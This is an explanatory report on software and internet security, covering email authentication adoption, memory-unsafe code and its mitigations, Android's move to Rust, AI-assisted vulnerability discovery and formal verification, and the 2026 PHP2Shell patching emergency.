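Estimates of how many domains use email authentication depend on which domains researchers examine. Berezin's *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail* (2026) found that 458,467 of the million most popular domains published a DMARC record in July 2026. In a broader sample of 5.5 million domains, DMARCguard's *Email Authentication 2026* (2026) found SPF on 56.0%, DMARC on 30.4% and DKIM on 22.7%. The DKIM figure is probably too low, because outsiders have to guess where a domain publishes its keys.

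Studies before 2019 found DMARC on fewer than 5% of domains. Large mail providers later forced many senders to adopt it. Few businesses can do without access to Gmail's users, and since February 2024 Google has required anyone who sends those users 5,000 or more messages a day to authenticate the messages. Yahoo introduced similar rules, and Microsoft followed in 2025. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* states that from November 2025 Gmail would increasingly reject messages that broke its rules.

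The pressure partly worked. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* cites Google's figure of a 65% drop in unauthenticated messages to Gmail users. EasyDMARC's *2026 DMARC Adoption & Enforcement Report* (2026) found that the share of the top 1.8 million domains with a valid DMARC record rose from 29.1% in 2023 to 52.1% in early 2026. Valimail and EasyDMARC sell email authentication services, but Berezin also sees a jump in adoption after the new rules.

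But the providers accept a DMARC record that requests no action against failing mail, and many domain owners published nothing stricter. Only 46.9% of the DMARC records in Berezin's count, covering about a fifth of the million domains, request that receivers quarantine or reject all failing mail. More than 58,000 domains have identical records requesting no action, presumably copied from a guide.

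Owners have some reason to hesitate, because a strict policy can block their own newsletters or forwarded messages if they have misconfigured something. One man who runs mail servers for his family commented under Berezin's article that he already had trouble getting mail into Gmail and feared a stricter policy would make it worse.

### Why the results differ

The model helps to explain why these additions spread so unevenly.

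| Addition | What an early adopter gains | Who could push the rest | Use in 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTPS | Protection for its own visitors at once | A few browser makers | About 97% to over 99% of Chrome page loads on public sites |
| DNSSEC | Little until resolvers check | Domain registries, through prices and automation | 7% of domains |
| RPKI records | Protection wherever large networks filter | National registries and large networks | 60% of IPv4 routes |
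| BGPsec | Almost nothing | Nobody so far | None outside tests |
| DMARC record | Easier delivery to large mail providers | Those providers | About half of popular domains |
| Strict DMARC policy | Fewer forgeries in its name, with some risk to its own mail | The same providers, which do not yet require it | About a fifth of popular domains |

Browsers already supported HTTPS, so a website that adopted it protected all its visitors even if no other site did. The main obstacle was cost, which is why free certificates made such a difference. Free software would do much less for BGPsec, because an early adopter gains almost nothing from it.

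Forcing an upgrade also requires someone who can refuse the old version and has a reason to do so. Browser makers and large mail providers have both, partly because their markets are so concentrated. Users get better security this way, but they also depend more on a few companies. Berezin found that Google and Microsoft receive the mail for 38.6% of popular domains that accept email, so a decision or failure at either company affects a large part of the world's email.

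### How much of premise 3 survives

Taken literally, premise 3 has held up well. There has never been a day when everyone switched, and none of these additions replaced the protocol beneath it. HTTPS carries ordinary HTTP inside an encrypted connection, DNSSEC adds records to the existing DNS, and mail servers still use SMTP.

But the argument from insecure foundations depends on the stronger claim that the weaknesses remain because removing them costs too much, and the web is a clear counterexample. A clinic can now protect its web traffic from the networks in between for almost nothing by encrypting it at the ends, as the end-to-end argument recommends. Browser makers and the sponsors of Let's Encrypt paid much of the bill, however, and web encryption took about 25 years from Netscape's first version to become nearly universal.

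A more accurate premise would be that nobody can replace a widely used protocol all at once, and that a secure addition spreads only if early adopters benefit before others adopt it, or if someone can make the others adopt it. Where neither condition is met, as with BGPsec, premise 3 holds for now, even though a technical solution has existed for years.

The weakness also remains after a secure version is widely adopted, because attackers can use the old version for as long as others accept it. Chrome began warning users about unencrypted public connections by default only in October 2026, and users can still click past the warning. DNS resolvers still accept answers for unsigned domains, and networks still accept routes without signed records.

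## Memory-unsafe code: patching, hardening and replacing it

A network protocol is hard to replace because people at both ends have to change, but a developer can switch to a safer programming language alone, one program at a time. Languages are therefore a good test of premise 4, that protection added later does not make up for what the design left out. C and C++ do not provide memory safety, the guarantee that a program reads and writes only memory it is allowed to use at that moment. Engineers have spent decades trying to compensate for this.

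### Two memory errors

One common error is to write past the end of a buffer, a stretch of memory that a program sets aside for data:

```c
char name[8];
strcpy(name, "Alexandra");
```

The first line reserves eight bytes for a patient's first name. "Alexandra" takes ten, counting the zero byte that ends a C string, so the last two bytes overwrite whatever comes next in memory.

The other is to use memory after the program has freed it, which means giving it back for other uses:

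```c
char *note = malloc(100);
free(note);
strcpy(note, "call back");
```

Here the program obtains 100 bytes, gives them back, and then writes to them. In a longer program, another task might have received the same memory in the meantime and stored the receptionist's access rights there. An attacker who controls the text of the note could then change those rights.

A compiler may warn about examples as short as these. In real programs, the name comes from a web form, and the code that frees the memory may be thousands of lines away from the code that later uses it.

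C permits both errors because a C pointer is just an address. The language keeps no record of how much memory the program may use at that address, or whether the program has since freed that memory. C++ kept C's pointers to remain compatible with existing C code. It offers safer alternatives, but programmers don't have to use them. The bounds checks that Hoare's customers insisted on would catch the first error but not the second.

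Reading the wrong memory can be as harmful as writing to it. The Heartbleed flaw of 2014 let anyone on the internet read up to 64 kilobytes at a time from the memory of servers that used OpenSSL, sometimes including their secret keys.

In 2019 Microsoft reported that about 70% of the vulnerabilities it fixed each year were memory errors. Google found the same share in 2020 among serious bugs in Chromium, the open-source code behind its Chrome browser. The share is lower in curl, a widely used C program for transferring data. OSnews' *A twenty five year old curl bug* puts it at about 40% of all vulnerabilities and 50% of the most serious.

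### Patching

A patch removes one error, and only from the machines that install it. It does nothing about errors that nobody has found. *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), by the code-hosting company GitHub, estimated that a vulnerability in open-source software typically goes unnoticed for 218 weeks. Developers then take about 4 weeks to release a fix, another 10 weeks pass before users receive an alert, and those who apply the fix take about one more. By these figures, fixing, announcing and installing every patch as soon as the flaw was discovered would shorten the exposure by less than 7%. GitHub's method probably overstates the 218 weeks. The weeks after disclosure are also more dangerous than those before it, because attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw.

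Some machines never get the patch. In November 2026, Google fixed a buffer overflow in the part of Android that makes preview images. The flaw could let an attacker take over a phone without its owner doing anything. According to Cybernews' *Millions of Android phones face massive hacking risk* (2026), 43.6% of active Android devices run versions too old to receive the fix.

### Hardening

Hardening leaves the errors in place and makes them harder to exploit. Most computers and phones now combine several measures, and attackers have found ways around each of them:

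- A stack canary is a secret random value that the compiler places between a task's buffers and the address to which the program will return. If an overflow changes the value, the program stops. Attackers look for errors that skip over the canary, or for another flaw that reveals it.
- Non-executable memory prevents the processor from running data as a program, as Multics hardware could. Attackers responded by stringing together fragments of code that the program already contains.
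- Randomized addresses put the parts of a program in different places each time it starts, so attackers don't know where those fragments are. They often use a second flaw to find out.
- Control-flow checks allow a program to jump only to places its code could legitimately reach. An attacker can still misuse permitted jumps, or leave the jumps alone and change data, such as whether a user counts as a doctor.

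These measures often force attackers to combine several flaws where one used to be enough, but they rarely guarantee that an attack will fail. Arm's memory tagging, for example, labels pointers and pieces of memory, and stops the program when a pointer's label differs from that of the memory it tries to access. There are only 16 labels, so a stray pointer can match by chance. Phone makers still find such methods worthwhile. Apple added Memory Integrity Enforcement to the iPhone 17 to counter spyware, according to BGR's *Your Google Pixel 10 Just Got A Major Security Upgrade* (2026).

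Hardening also uses extra memory and slows software on every device for as long as the unsafe code is in use. Google (2024) concluded that patching, hardening and searching for flaws had all strengthened software but, even together, had not reduced the risk from memory errors to an acceptable level.

### Removing the whole class of error

Memory-safe languages rule out these errors in the code they check. In Java and Kotlin, a garbage collector frees memory only when no pointer to it remains. Rust, which can replace C in low-level software, instead gives every piece of memory a single owner. The program frees the memory when its owner goes out of scope, and the compiler rejects any program that might use the memory afterwards. Rust also checks array bounds, at run time if necessary.

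Rust's memory-safety guarantee has limits. Some tasks, such as controlling hardware, need operations that the compiler cannot verify, so programmers have to mark these as "unsafe" and check them by hand. A memory error in C++ code can also overwrite the data of Rust code running in the same process. And a memory-safe language does not prevent other kinds of mistakes, such as forgetting to check who is requesting a patient's notes.

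Fil-C is a compiler that makes existing C and C++ programs memory-safe. It gives every pointer a hidden record of the memory it may use, and adds a check to every operation that could cause a memory error. When a program frees memory, Fil-C disables all pointers to it. Any memory error stops the program. OpenSSH and the main implementation of Python run when compiled with Fil-C, with few or no changes, and nearly everything else on a Linux system above the kernel can too.

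Fil-C is strong evidence against the strict version of premise 4. It gives C programs a protection that C's designers left out, without requiring anyone to redesign them. Fil-C's *InvisiCaps* reports that programs can run about four times slower in bad cases. The news site LWN noticed no slowdown in the command-line program Bash, which spends most of its time running other programs. Developers also have to recompile every library a program uses, and cannot combine the result with Rust code. If the clinic's database ran on Fil-C, an attacker who found a memory error could crash it repeatedly, but could not use the error to read the notes. The clinic would still have to trust the kernel, which Fil-C does not cover.

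CHERI, developed by the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International, puts similar checks in the processor. Each pointer contains an address, the limits of the memory it may reach and what the program may do there. If software tries to forge a pointer, the processor marks it as invalid. Fil-C's *InvisiCaps By Example* notes that CHERI's pointers are wider than ordinary ones. On a 64-bit machine they take up 16 bytes instead of 8, so some C code needs changes. CHERI reliably stops a program from going past the end of a buffer, but catching uses of freed memory requires additional software to find and cancel old pointers. CHERI also needs new processors, and Arm has built an experimental one called Morello.

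### Android's change of language

Google has the best-documented record of moving a large system away from C and C++. From about 2019, it wrote more and more of Android's new code in memory-safe languages and mostly left the old code alone, apart from fixing bugs. It added Rust in 2021. According to Google's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13* (2022), Android 13 was the first release in which most of the new code was memory-safe.

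Over the same years, memory errors made up a shrinking share of Android's reported vulnerabilities:

| Year | Share that were memory errors |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 76% |
| 2020 and 2021 | More than half |
| 2022 | 35% |
| 2023 | Between 24% and 35% |
| 2024 | 24% |
| 2025 | Below 20% |

The 2022 figure comes from LWN's *Memory Safe Languages in Android 13 (Google security blog)*, and the 2025 figure comes from Vander Stoep's *Rust in Android* (2025). Memory errors fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022. They rose slightly in 2023, and Google expected about 36 in 2024.

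Taken alone, the shares exaggerate the improvement because, judging by the counts, reports of other vulnerabilities rose from about 70 in 2019 to nearly 160 in 2022. If they had stayed at 70, memory errors would still have made up 55% of the total in 2022. But the fall of more than 60% in the number of memory errors matters a great deal, because they are the more dangerous type. In 2022 they accounted for about a third of Android's vulnerabilities but 86% of those Google rated critical.

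Google acknowledged in 2022 that the correlation did not prove that the new languages caused the decline. It had also introduced hardening and testing tools for its C and C++ code over the same period. It argued that these tools could not explain the whole decline, because other projects had adopted them without a similar drop.

The Rust code itself provides more direct evidence. By late 2025 Android contained about 5 million lines of Rust, and Google had found one memory error in it that could have been a vulnerability. Google fixed the error, a buffer overflow in the image-reading library CrabbyAVIF, before release. Vander Stoep calculates a rate of 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's older C and C++ code.

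That comparison somewhat overstates Rust's advantage. Flaws in new code take years to find, and with only one case, Rust's true rate could easily be five times higher. The C and C++ figure also reflects parts of Android with a particularly bad record, such as media and Bluetooth. Still, correcting for these biases could hardly close a gap of 5,000 to 1.

Hardening still helped in the CrabbyAVIF case. Android's standard memory allocator surrounds large blocks with inaccessible pages, so the overflow would have caused a crash instead of giving an attacker control.

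Rust also seems to have saved work. Google's developers spent about 25% less time reviewing changes in Rust than in C++, and withdrew medium and large changes about a quarter as often. Many of the developers wrote in both languages, which makes the comparison fairer, though they may have used them for different tasks. If Rust does save work, a company gains from switching even if no other company switches.

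### Why old code can become safer

It may seem strange that memory errors declined when most of Android was still written in C and C++. Google's explanation is that flaws in code that nobody changes become rarer as people find and fix them. If each flaw has the same chance of discovery every year, the number left after t years is

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(−t/h),

where N₀ is the number at the start and h is the half-life, the time it takes to find half of them.

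Suppose a program contains 1,000 hidden memory errors with a half-life of two years, so people find about 29% of the remaining errors each year. If developers add about 290 new ones a year, the number of hidden errors stays near 1,000, however quickly developers patch the ones that are found. If they write all new code in a safe language, the number falls to 500 after two years, 250 after four and about 31 after ten. If only half of the new code is safe, it settles near 500.

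The model also explains why Google did not begin with a rewrite. After ten years, C code has only one thirty-second of its original errors left. Writing new code in Rust instead of C therefore prevents 32 times as many errors as rewriting the same amount of ten-year-old C code would remove.

In its simulation, Google assumed that vulnerabilities last 2.5 years on average, which is a half-life of about 1.7 years. It also assumed that the code doubles in size every six years and that switching to memory-safe languages takes ten years. The number of vulnerabilities fell in the simulation even though the amount of unsafe code kept growing.

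### How long flaws last elsewhere

Independent studies support the shape of the curve more strongly than its rate of decay. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) examined more than 5,000 vulnerabilities in 11 open-source projects written mainly in C and C++. It used the age of the lines changed by each fix to estimate when the flaw entered the code. The lifetimes fitted an exponential curve well, with an average of about four years and a half-life of 2.9 years. Within a single project, memory errors lasted about as long as other flaws.

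Google cites this study as showing that the vast majority of vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code. That reading is generous, because with a half-life of 2.9 years, a quarter of the flaws last longer than 5.7 years.

The differences between projects matter more than the average. The table shows how many flaws would remain after ten years if each project's median flaw lifetime were its half-life. The figure for curl comes from *A twenty-five years old curl bug* by its lead developer, Stenberg (2024), and the others come from Alexopoulos and colleagues.

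| Project | Median lifetime of a flaw | Left after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 1.6 years | 1% |
| Firefox | 3.0 years | 10% |
| Linux kernel | 3.7 years | 16% |
| OpenSSL | 6.9 years | 36% |
| curl | 7.1 years | 38% |

These percentages are probably too low, because studies include only flaws that someone has found. Flaws also look shorter-lived than they are in a growing program, because much of its code is too new to contain old ones. If a program doubles in size every six years, a measured average lifetime of 2.5 years implies a true average of about 3.5.

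The results also depend on how researchers date a flaw. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues dated each flaw from the newest line that its fix changed, and found a median age of only 308 days for Firefox. Both Firefox and the operating system OpenBSD had fewer known flaws per line as they aged, but new code was not reliably safer than before. Ageing therefore helps, but does not make up for a constant supply of new unsafe code.

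Old code can still account for most of the flaws that people find. In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter found that 62% of the 140 vulnerabilities reported in OpenBSD between 1998 and 2005 were already there at the start of that period. Over the same years, the code from before 1998 shrank from the whole system to 61% of it, so it produced only slightly less than its share of flaws. Reports of these old flaws became less frequent, but slowly.

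### The objection that people still search old code

Reports of flaws may decline only because people have stopped looking. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla argued that the data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery over long periods. If the rate is constant, a program may have so many flaws that fixing some of them makes little difference.

Recent discoveries in curl show how many vulnerabilities a new search can find. In an April 2026 post recorded by the Luxembourg computer security centre CIRCL (2026), Stenberg said that four of curl's eight newest vulnerabilities had been in the code for more than 20 years. A single release in October fixed 22 vulnerabilities, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*. The most in any whole year up to mid-2025 was 24, in 2016, partly because of a security audit.

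The decay model predicts that some flaws will be very old. With a half-life of seven years, one flaw in eight survives for 21 years. But the model assumes that a flaw's chance of discovery stays the same from year to year. Better tools, including AI systems that look for bugs, suddenly raise that chance and expose many flaws in old code at once. Attackers with the same tools may find them first.

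The objection is therefore a reason not to rely on age alone, but it does not weaken the case for writing new code in safe languages, since such code adds no memory errors except possibly in its unsafe parts. That policy suits Android, where developers add a great deal of code and many people look for flaws. It helps much less with programs such as OpenSSL and curl, where more than a third of the flaws may remain after a decade. Changes to such programs are also hard to evaluate. Stenberg (2025) says in *More views on curl vulnerabilities* that because flaws in curl last so long, the effect of a change made today will not be clear for many years.

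Google itself makes exceptions for old code that handles untrusted data. It has replaced Chromium's C and C++ code for reading PNG images, JSON data and web fonts with Rust, and in 2026 it added a Rust DNS parser to the Pixel 10's modem. It has also used AI to translate a C library for GIF images into Rust, as InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports.

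### What governments ask for

The NSA advised organisations in 2022 to use memory-safe languages whenever possible. In December 2023, security agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom urged software makers to publish plans for eliminating memory errors. Such plans may have to cover a lot of code. The FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) found that more than half of critical open-source projects are written in memory-unsafe languages, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

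In guidance first issued in October 2024, CISA and the FBI call it dangerous to start a new product in a memory-unsafe language if a safe alternative is readily available. They ask makers of existing products written in such languages to publish a plan for dealing with memory-safety flaws by 1 January 2026, unless they will stop supporting the product before 2030. The plan should start with the most important code, such as code that faces the network or handles encryption. The guidance is more demanding than Google's general rule for Android because it includes old code, but it is voluntary.

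## What it costs to find flaws in old code, rewrite it or prove it correct

Premise 3 is partly the claim that replacing the insecure layers would cost more than anyone will pay. The owner of an old C program can search it for flaws, translate it into a safer language, or prove that certain errors cannot occur. All three used to require scarce experts, but AI systems now do much of the work, so some of the old cost estimates are out of date.

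### Penetrate and patch

In 1972, James P. Anderson led a study of computer security for the US Air Force. A common way to test a system at the time was to have experts break into it and then fix the flaws they had exploited, a method critics came to call "penetrate and patch". It has the weakness Rushby described, that failed attacks do not show that a system has no flaws. The study recommended building systems around a security kernel, which Karger and Schell also proposed for Multics two years later.

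Penetrate and patch can still be worth the money if flaws are rare. Aitel and Geer (2025), in *AI and Secure Code Generation*, call this the biggest unknown: removing one flaw out of six helps, and removing one out of 6,000 does not. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of finding each flaw and needs only one. With N flaws, the chance of success is

1 − 0.99ᴺ.

With six flaws this is 5.9%, and repairing one lowers it to 4.9%. With 600 flaws it is 99.8%, and repairing 300 lowers it only to 95%.

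### What AI has changed about finding flaws

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) explains that Anthropic limited access to a few large technology companies through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic wanted to let defenders repair their software before attackers had a similar model.

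Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding a flaw, such as noticing that a buffer can overflow, from exploiting it, which means working out the exact input that turns the overflow into control of the machine. The announcement of Mythos Preview had grouped these two abilities together. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

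In one of Anthropic's own tests, the model had five attempts at exploiting each of 50 known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. It produced a working exploit in 181 of the 250 attempts, while its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, managed two. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* points out that every attempt began with a crash someone had already found, and that the test left out Firefox's sandbox and other defences. An attacker would therefore do worse against the real browser.

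It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. At 21 large organisations, reports of serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so more searching could explain much of the increase. Epoch AI thinks earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's main advantages were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered.

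Epoch AI's hardest case was curl, whose developers had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in it and raised four false alarms. In October, curl's developers fixed 22 vulnerabilities, most of which were probably already there during that search, given how long flaws in curl last. Finding so little was therefore poor evidence that the code was sound, as the critics of penetrate and patch would have predicted.

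Newer models also miss bugs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) describes a test on 21 known logic bugs, cases in which a program breaks a rule it is supposed to follow. Given only the source code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of them and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. The models may have memorized some of the bugs during training. Of the nine that no model could recall when asked, Mythos 5.2 found five. The same runs turned up 316 other bugs in old versions of the four programs tested, 127 of which Anthropic was still reporting to the developers.

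Finding flaws has become much cheaper than dealing with them. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for its search of open-source software:

| Stage | Flaws by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by its models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

The stages overlap because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports directly to maintainers without outside review. Reviewers checked the most serious candidates first, so their 94% confirmation rate may not hold for the rest.

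Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck doubts that rate. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026), he examined the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's public ledger and found 1,654 duplicates, 419 withdrawn findings and only 217 flaws marked as fixed. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, checked 34 of 45 reports from the project and judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities. Every false report takes up a maintainer's time. Techzine reports that a serious flaw takes two weeks on average to patch, and that some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

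Anthropic has argued that hunting for single flaws never guarantees security. It also recommends reducing the amount of code an attacker can reach, which lowers the risk from every unknown flaw in the code that is no longer reachable. TechRadar's *Claude flags nearly 500 worrying open source security issues* gives an example from OpenSSH, the main implementation of SSH. Strangers could reach 4,500 lines of experimental code before the program checked whether its owner had turned that feature on. Since a change in version 10.6, people who have not logged in can no longer reach about 20% of the code.

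### The PHP emergency

In October 2026, two flaws in the PHP runtime, together called PHP2Shell, set off a race to repair systems before they were attacked. PHP is a programming language behind about 70% of websites, and its runtime, the shared layer that runs PHP programs, is written in C. If the clinic's appointment program were written in PHP, its developer could not have removed the flaws by changing the program.

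OVHcloud's *php2shell* (2026) explains how two PHP flaws work. A PHP process handles one web request after another. If a request exceeds its memory limit, PHP skips straight to cleanup. An attacker could trigger the first flaw by uploading a file sized to exceed the limit while PHP was still preparing the request. PHP then cleaned up half-prepared data and left its memory in an inconsistent state. The second flaw let data left over from one request be read during the next. Under certain conditions, an attacker could combine the two to run commands on the server without a password.

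Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) reports that PHP's maintainers had known about the problem for two years. They did not see it as urgent, and debated how to fix it without breaking other people's extensions. The PHP Foundation had one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. A two-month outside audit of PHP in 2024 had not led to a fix either. PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) states that the budget covered only the most critical parts, and heise online's *PHP security check uncovers critical vulnerabilities* reports that the auditors rated the code's general security as good.

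Turning the PHP flaws into a working attack took a very long chain of steps. Researchers at the security company Wiz, quoted in Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026), said this was at the edge of what people could practically do without AI. According to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026), researchers at the company Calif found the flaws in August with the help of an AI model, but a person decided where to look, building on a similar bug from 2004.

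The maintainers planned to release the repair together with the companies that distribute PHP, but details leaked, so they published it a day early, on 21 October. Within hours, attackers were scanning for vulnerable servers. London's Metropolitan Police and parts of the Dutch government took websites offline as a precaution. The first confirmed successful attacks hit decoy servers set up by a researcher (Root.cz, *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí*, 2026).

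About three weeks after the repair, ITPro reported millions of attempts but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. One reason is that attackers had to know the exact version and build of PHP on a server to take it over. Some break-ins may also have gone unnoticed. The defenders seem to have succeeded this time, but the October repair did not make PHP secure. The next release, less than a month later, fixed 18 numbered vulnerabilities. Cybernews' *PHP releases emergency patches for critical remote code execution flaws* (2026) notes that the PHP team considered some of them as dangerous as PHP2Shell.

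### Translating C into Rust

Translating a C program into Rust could remove most of its memory errors without anyone having to find them first. In 2024 DARPA announced a programme called TRACTOR, short for "Translating All C to Rust", which aims to automate this translation and match the work of a skilled Rust programmer.

For years, a simpler kind of tool has been able to translate C to Rust line by line, but it turns C's pointers into raw pointers that the Rust compiler does not check. It has to mark most of the result as "unsafe", and the original code's buffer overflows remain.

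To write safe Rust, a translator needs information that the C code leaves out. Consider this declaration from the clinic's program:

```c
void print_label(char *name);
```

Old code may pass a name to a function without specifying how much memory the name occupies, whether the function may change it, or who frees the memory afterwards. The original programmer may have known all this without writing it down. An AI model can often infer these details from the rest of the program, but a wrong guess can change what the program does.

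Google checked its AI translation of a GIF library from C to Rust with differential fuzzing, which runs the old and new versions on huge numbers of generated inputs and compares the results. This can miss a difference that appears only on an input nobody tried. Some differences are also desirable, because the Rust version should stop where the C version writes past the end of a buffer.

Translating old code into Rust can lose quirks that other programs rely on, or support for old processors that Rust's compiler does not cover. The project may also lose the people who understood the code, if they don't know Rust. Copying the old logic keeps its mistakes, and rewriting it can add new ones. Translation gains little for old code whose memory errors have mostly been found. Programs such as curl and OpenSSL, in which flaws last longer, are better candidates.

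Programs translated into Rust also depend on Rust's compiler and standard library. Anthropic's tests of AI code review found a previously unknown bug in the compiler. The standard library contains some unsafe code. In a contest to verify the library, volunteers wrote safety conditions for functions by hand. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* reports that progress levelled off around October 2025 with only a small fraction covered. A tool that sets up the checks automatically then increased coverage about tenfold.

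### What a proof establishes

Testing can cover only a tiny part of what a program might receive. Even an input of 20 bytes has 256²⁰ possible values, or about 10⁴⁸. A proof can cover all of them. It establishes a statement of the form

for every input x in I, S(x, M(P, x)) holds,

where P is the program, I is the set of inputs considered, and M(P, x) is what a mathematical model of the machine predicts that P will do with x. S is the specification, a precise statement of what should happen. For the clinic, it might be that nobody but the patient and the treating staff receives the notes. The proof does not cover inputs outside I or requirements missing from S, and it may not hold on a real machine that differs from M.

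In a machine-checked proof, a small program verifies every logical step, so the proof's author does not need to be trusted. This suits AI models. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that it hardly matters if a model writes nonsense, because the checker will reject it and make the model try again. The checker must still be trusted, and Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean, a widely used proof language, has had bugs. Developers have therefore written Lean's checker in several programming languages so that the versions can check each other's results.

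Proving code correct used to take a great deal of labor. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying the 8,700 lines of C in seL4, the kernel that protected the flight software in DARPA's helicopter tests, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. At that rate of 435 lines per person-year, verifying ten million lines, roughly the size of a large operating system kernel, would take about 23,000 person-years.

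Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a joint project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude turned fuzzing tests written by the libraries' developers into specifications and wrote the proofs, which an established checker called Rocq verified. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), or about 750,000 for each of the 239 tests. That is far more than anyone could read, so the result depends on the automatic checker.

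Claude had to repair the code before some of the proofs could succeed. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* lists several bugs that years of fuzzing had missed. One, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than 2 gigabytes of memory.

The comparison with seL4 is too favorable to the newer project, because the new proofs establish much less. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the new proofs show that a test program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for inputs under 64 megabytes. A library that returned the wrong patient's notes could pass. The proofs also cover only what the tests do with each library, in programs that perform one task at a time on models of a RISC-V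 processor and Linux.

A large advantage of proving a property of the compiled code is that a compiler back door like Thompson's could not break that property unnoticed. But these proofs don't cover most servers and phones, which use other processors and so run different compiled code.

Google DeepMind has since proved a result closer to seL4's for the encryption code in the messaging app Signal. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* reports that DeepMind's AI agents wrote about 1.2 million lines of Lean for the reasoning behind the protocol and 5.3 million to connect it to the compiled code for Arm processors. The agents flagged about 1% of the codebase for people to review. The proof still covers only one component and does not protect messages from someone who has broken into the phone.

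*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, by a programmer who blogs as kirancodes, describes fuzzing a version of the compression library zlib that had been verified in Lean. The fuzzing revealed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, on which the verified program ran. The proof did not cover that runtime, so the program's guarantee depended on the runtime being correct, as premise 2 implies.

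Somebody also has to decide what the program should do. Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that attackers may exploit behaviour that the designers never thought to specify. Anthropic's test on 21 logic bugs suggests how much this matters. Claude Mythos 5 found eight of the bugs when it had to work out the rules from the code and then reason informally about whether the code obeyed them, and all 21 when the researchers told it the rules.

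Proofs also need maintenance. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) describes code whose proof failed in the newest version of the proof tool after seven years, although the code was unchanged and still correct. Ochem, whose company AdaCore sells such tools, estimated that repairing the proof by hand would take several days and gave the job to an AI agent.

### Who installs the repairs

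Better code protects nobody until it reaches the machines that need it. A simple formula for the cost of a repair is

F + n × c,

where F is the cost of finding the flaw and writing the fix, n is the number of machines, and c is the cost of updating each one. Suppose a maker of security cameras has sold 10,000 that cannot be updated, so the only remedy is to replace them at $50 each. If AI reduces F from $100,000 to $1,000, the total falls from $600,000 to $501,000, or by only about 17%.

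Each update costs very little when one company runs software for many customers. OVHcloud patched PHP for more than 6 million websites on 5,000 servers without the sites' owners having to do anything. The PHP project had released no fixes for eight old versions, 5.3 to 7.3, so OVHcloud wrote its own.

Some old code may have no one responsible for fixing it. When the emergency began, 73% of PHP installations ran versions that the project no longer supported. IBTimes UK's *Hackers Launch Millions of Attacks as Critical PHP Flaws Threaten Websites Worldwide* (2026) cites a scan that found roughly 884,000 machines on the internet running PHP 8.1 or older, though some may have received fixes from other suppliers. The forensics expert Hal Pomeranz told Help Net Security that many copies of PHP built into devices "will never be patched". Many Android phones are also too old to receive Google's latest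 fixes.

A filter in front of an old machine can block some attacks. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, gave even its free customers rules that blocked the known PHP attacks. But attackers began to vary their requests to get past the filters, and the PHP team said only an update would fully fix the problem.

In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software* (2026), the security specialist Bruce Schneier expects new and old software to fare differently. He describes a deliberately optimistic future in which developers use AI to find and fix flaws before they release a program. People might also have AI write small programs for a single task and delete them afterwards, which would give attackers little to study and little time. Schneier admits that such programs were generally full of vulnerabilities when he wrote, and that many of them will stay in use for years.

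Much old software, especially in household devices and industrial equipment, has no security team, and some cannot be updated at all. Schneier doubts that AI will become as good at repairing flaws as at finding them, because a repair must not break anything else. He expects attackers to concentrate on old software if defenders can find its flaws but cannot reliably patch them.

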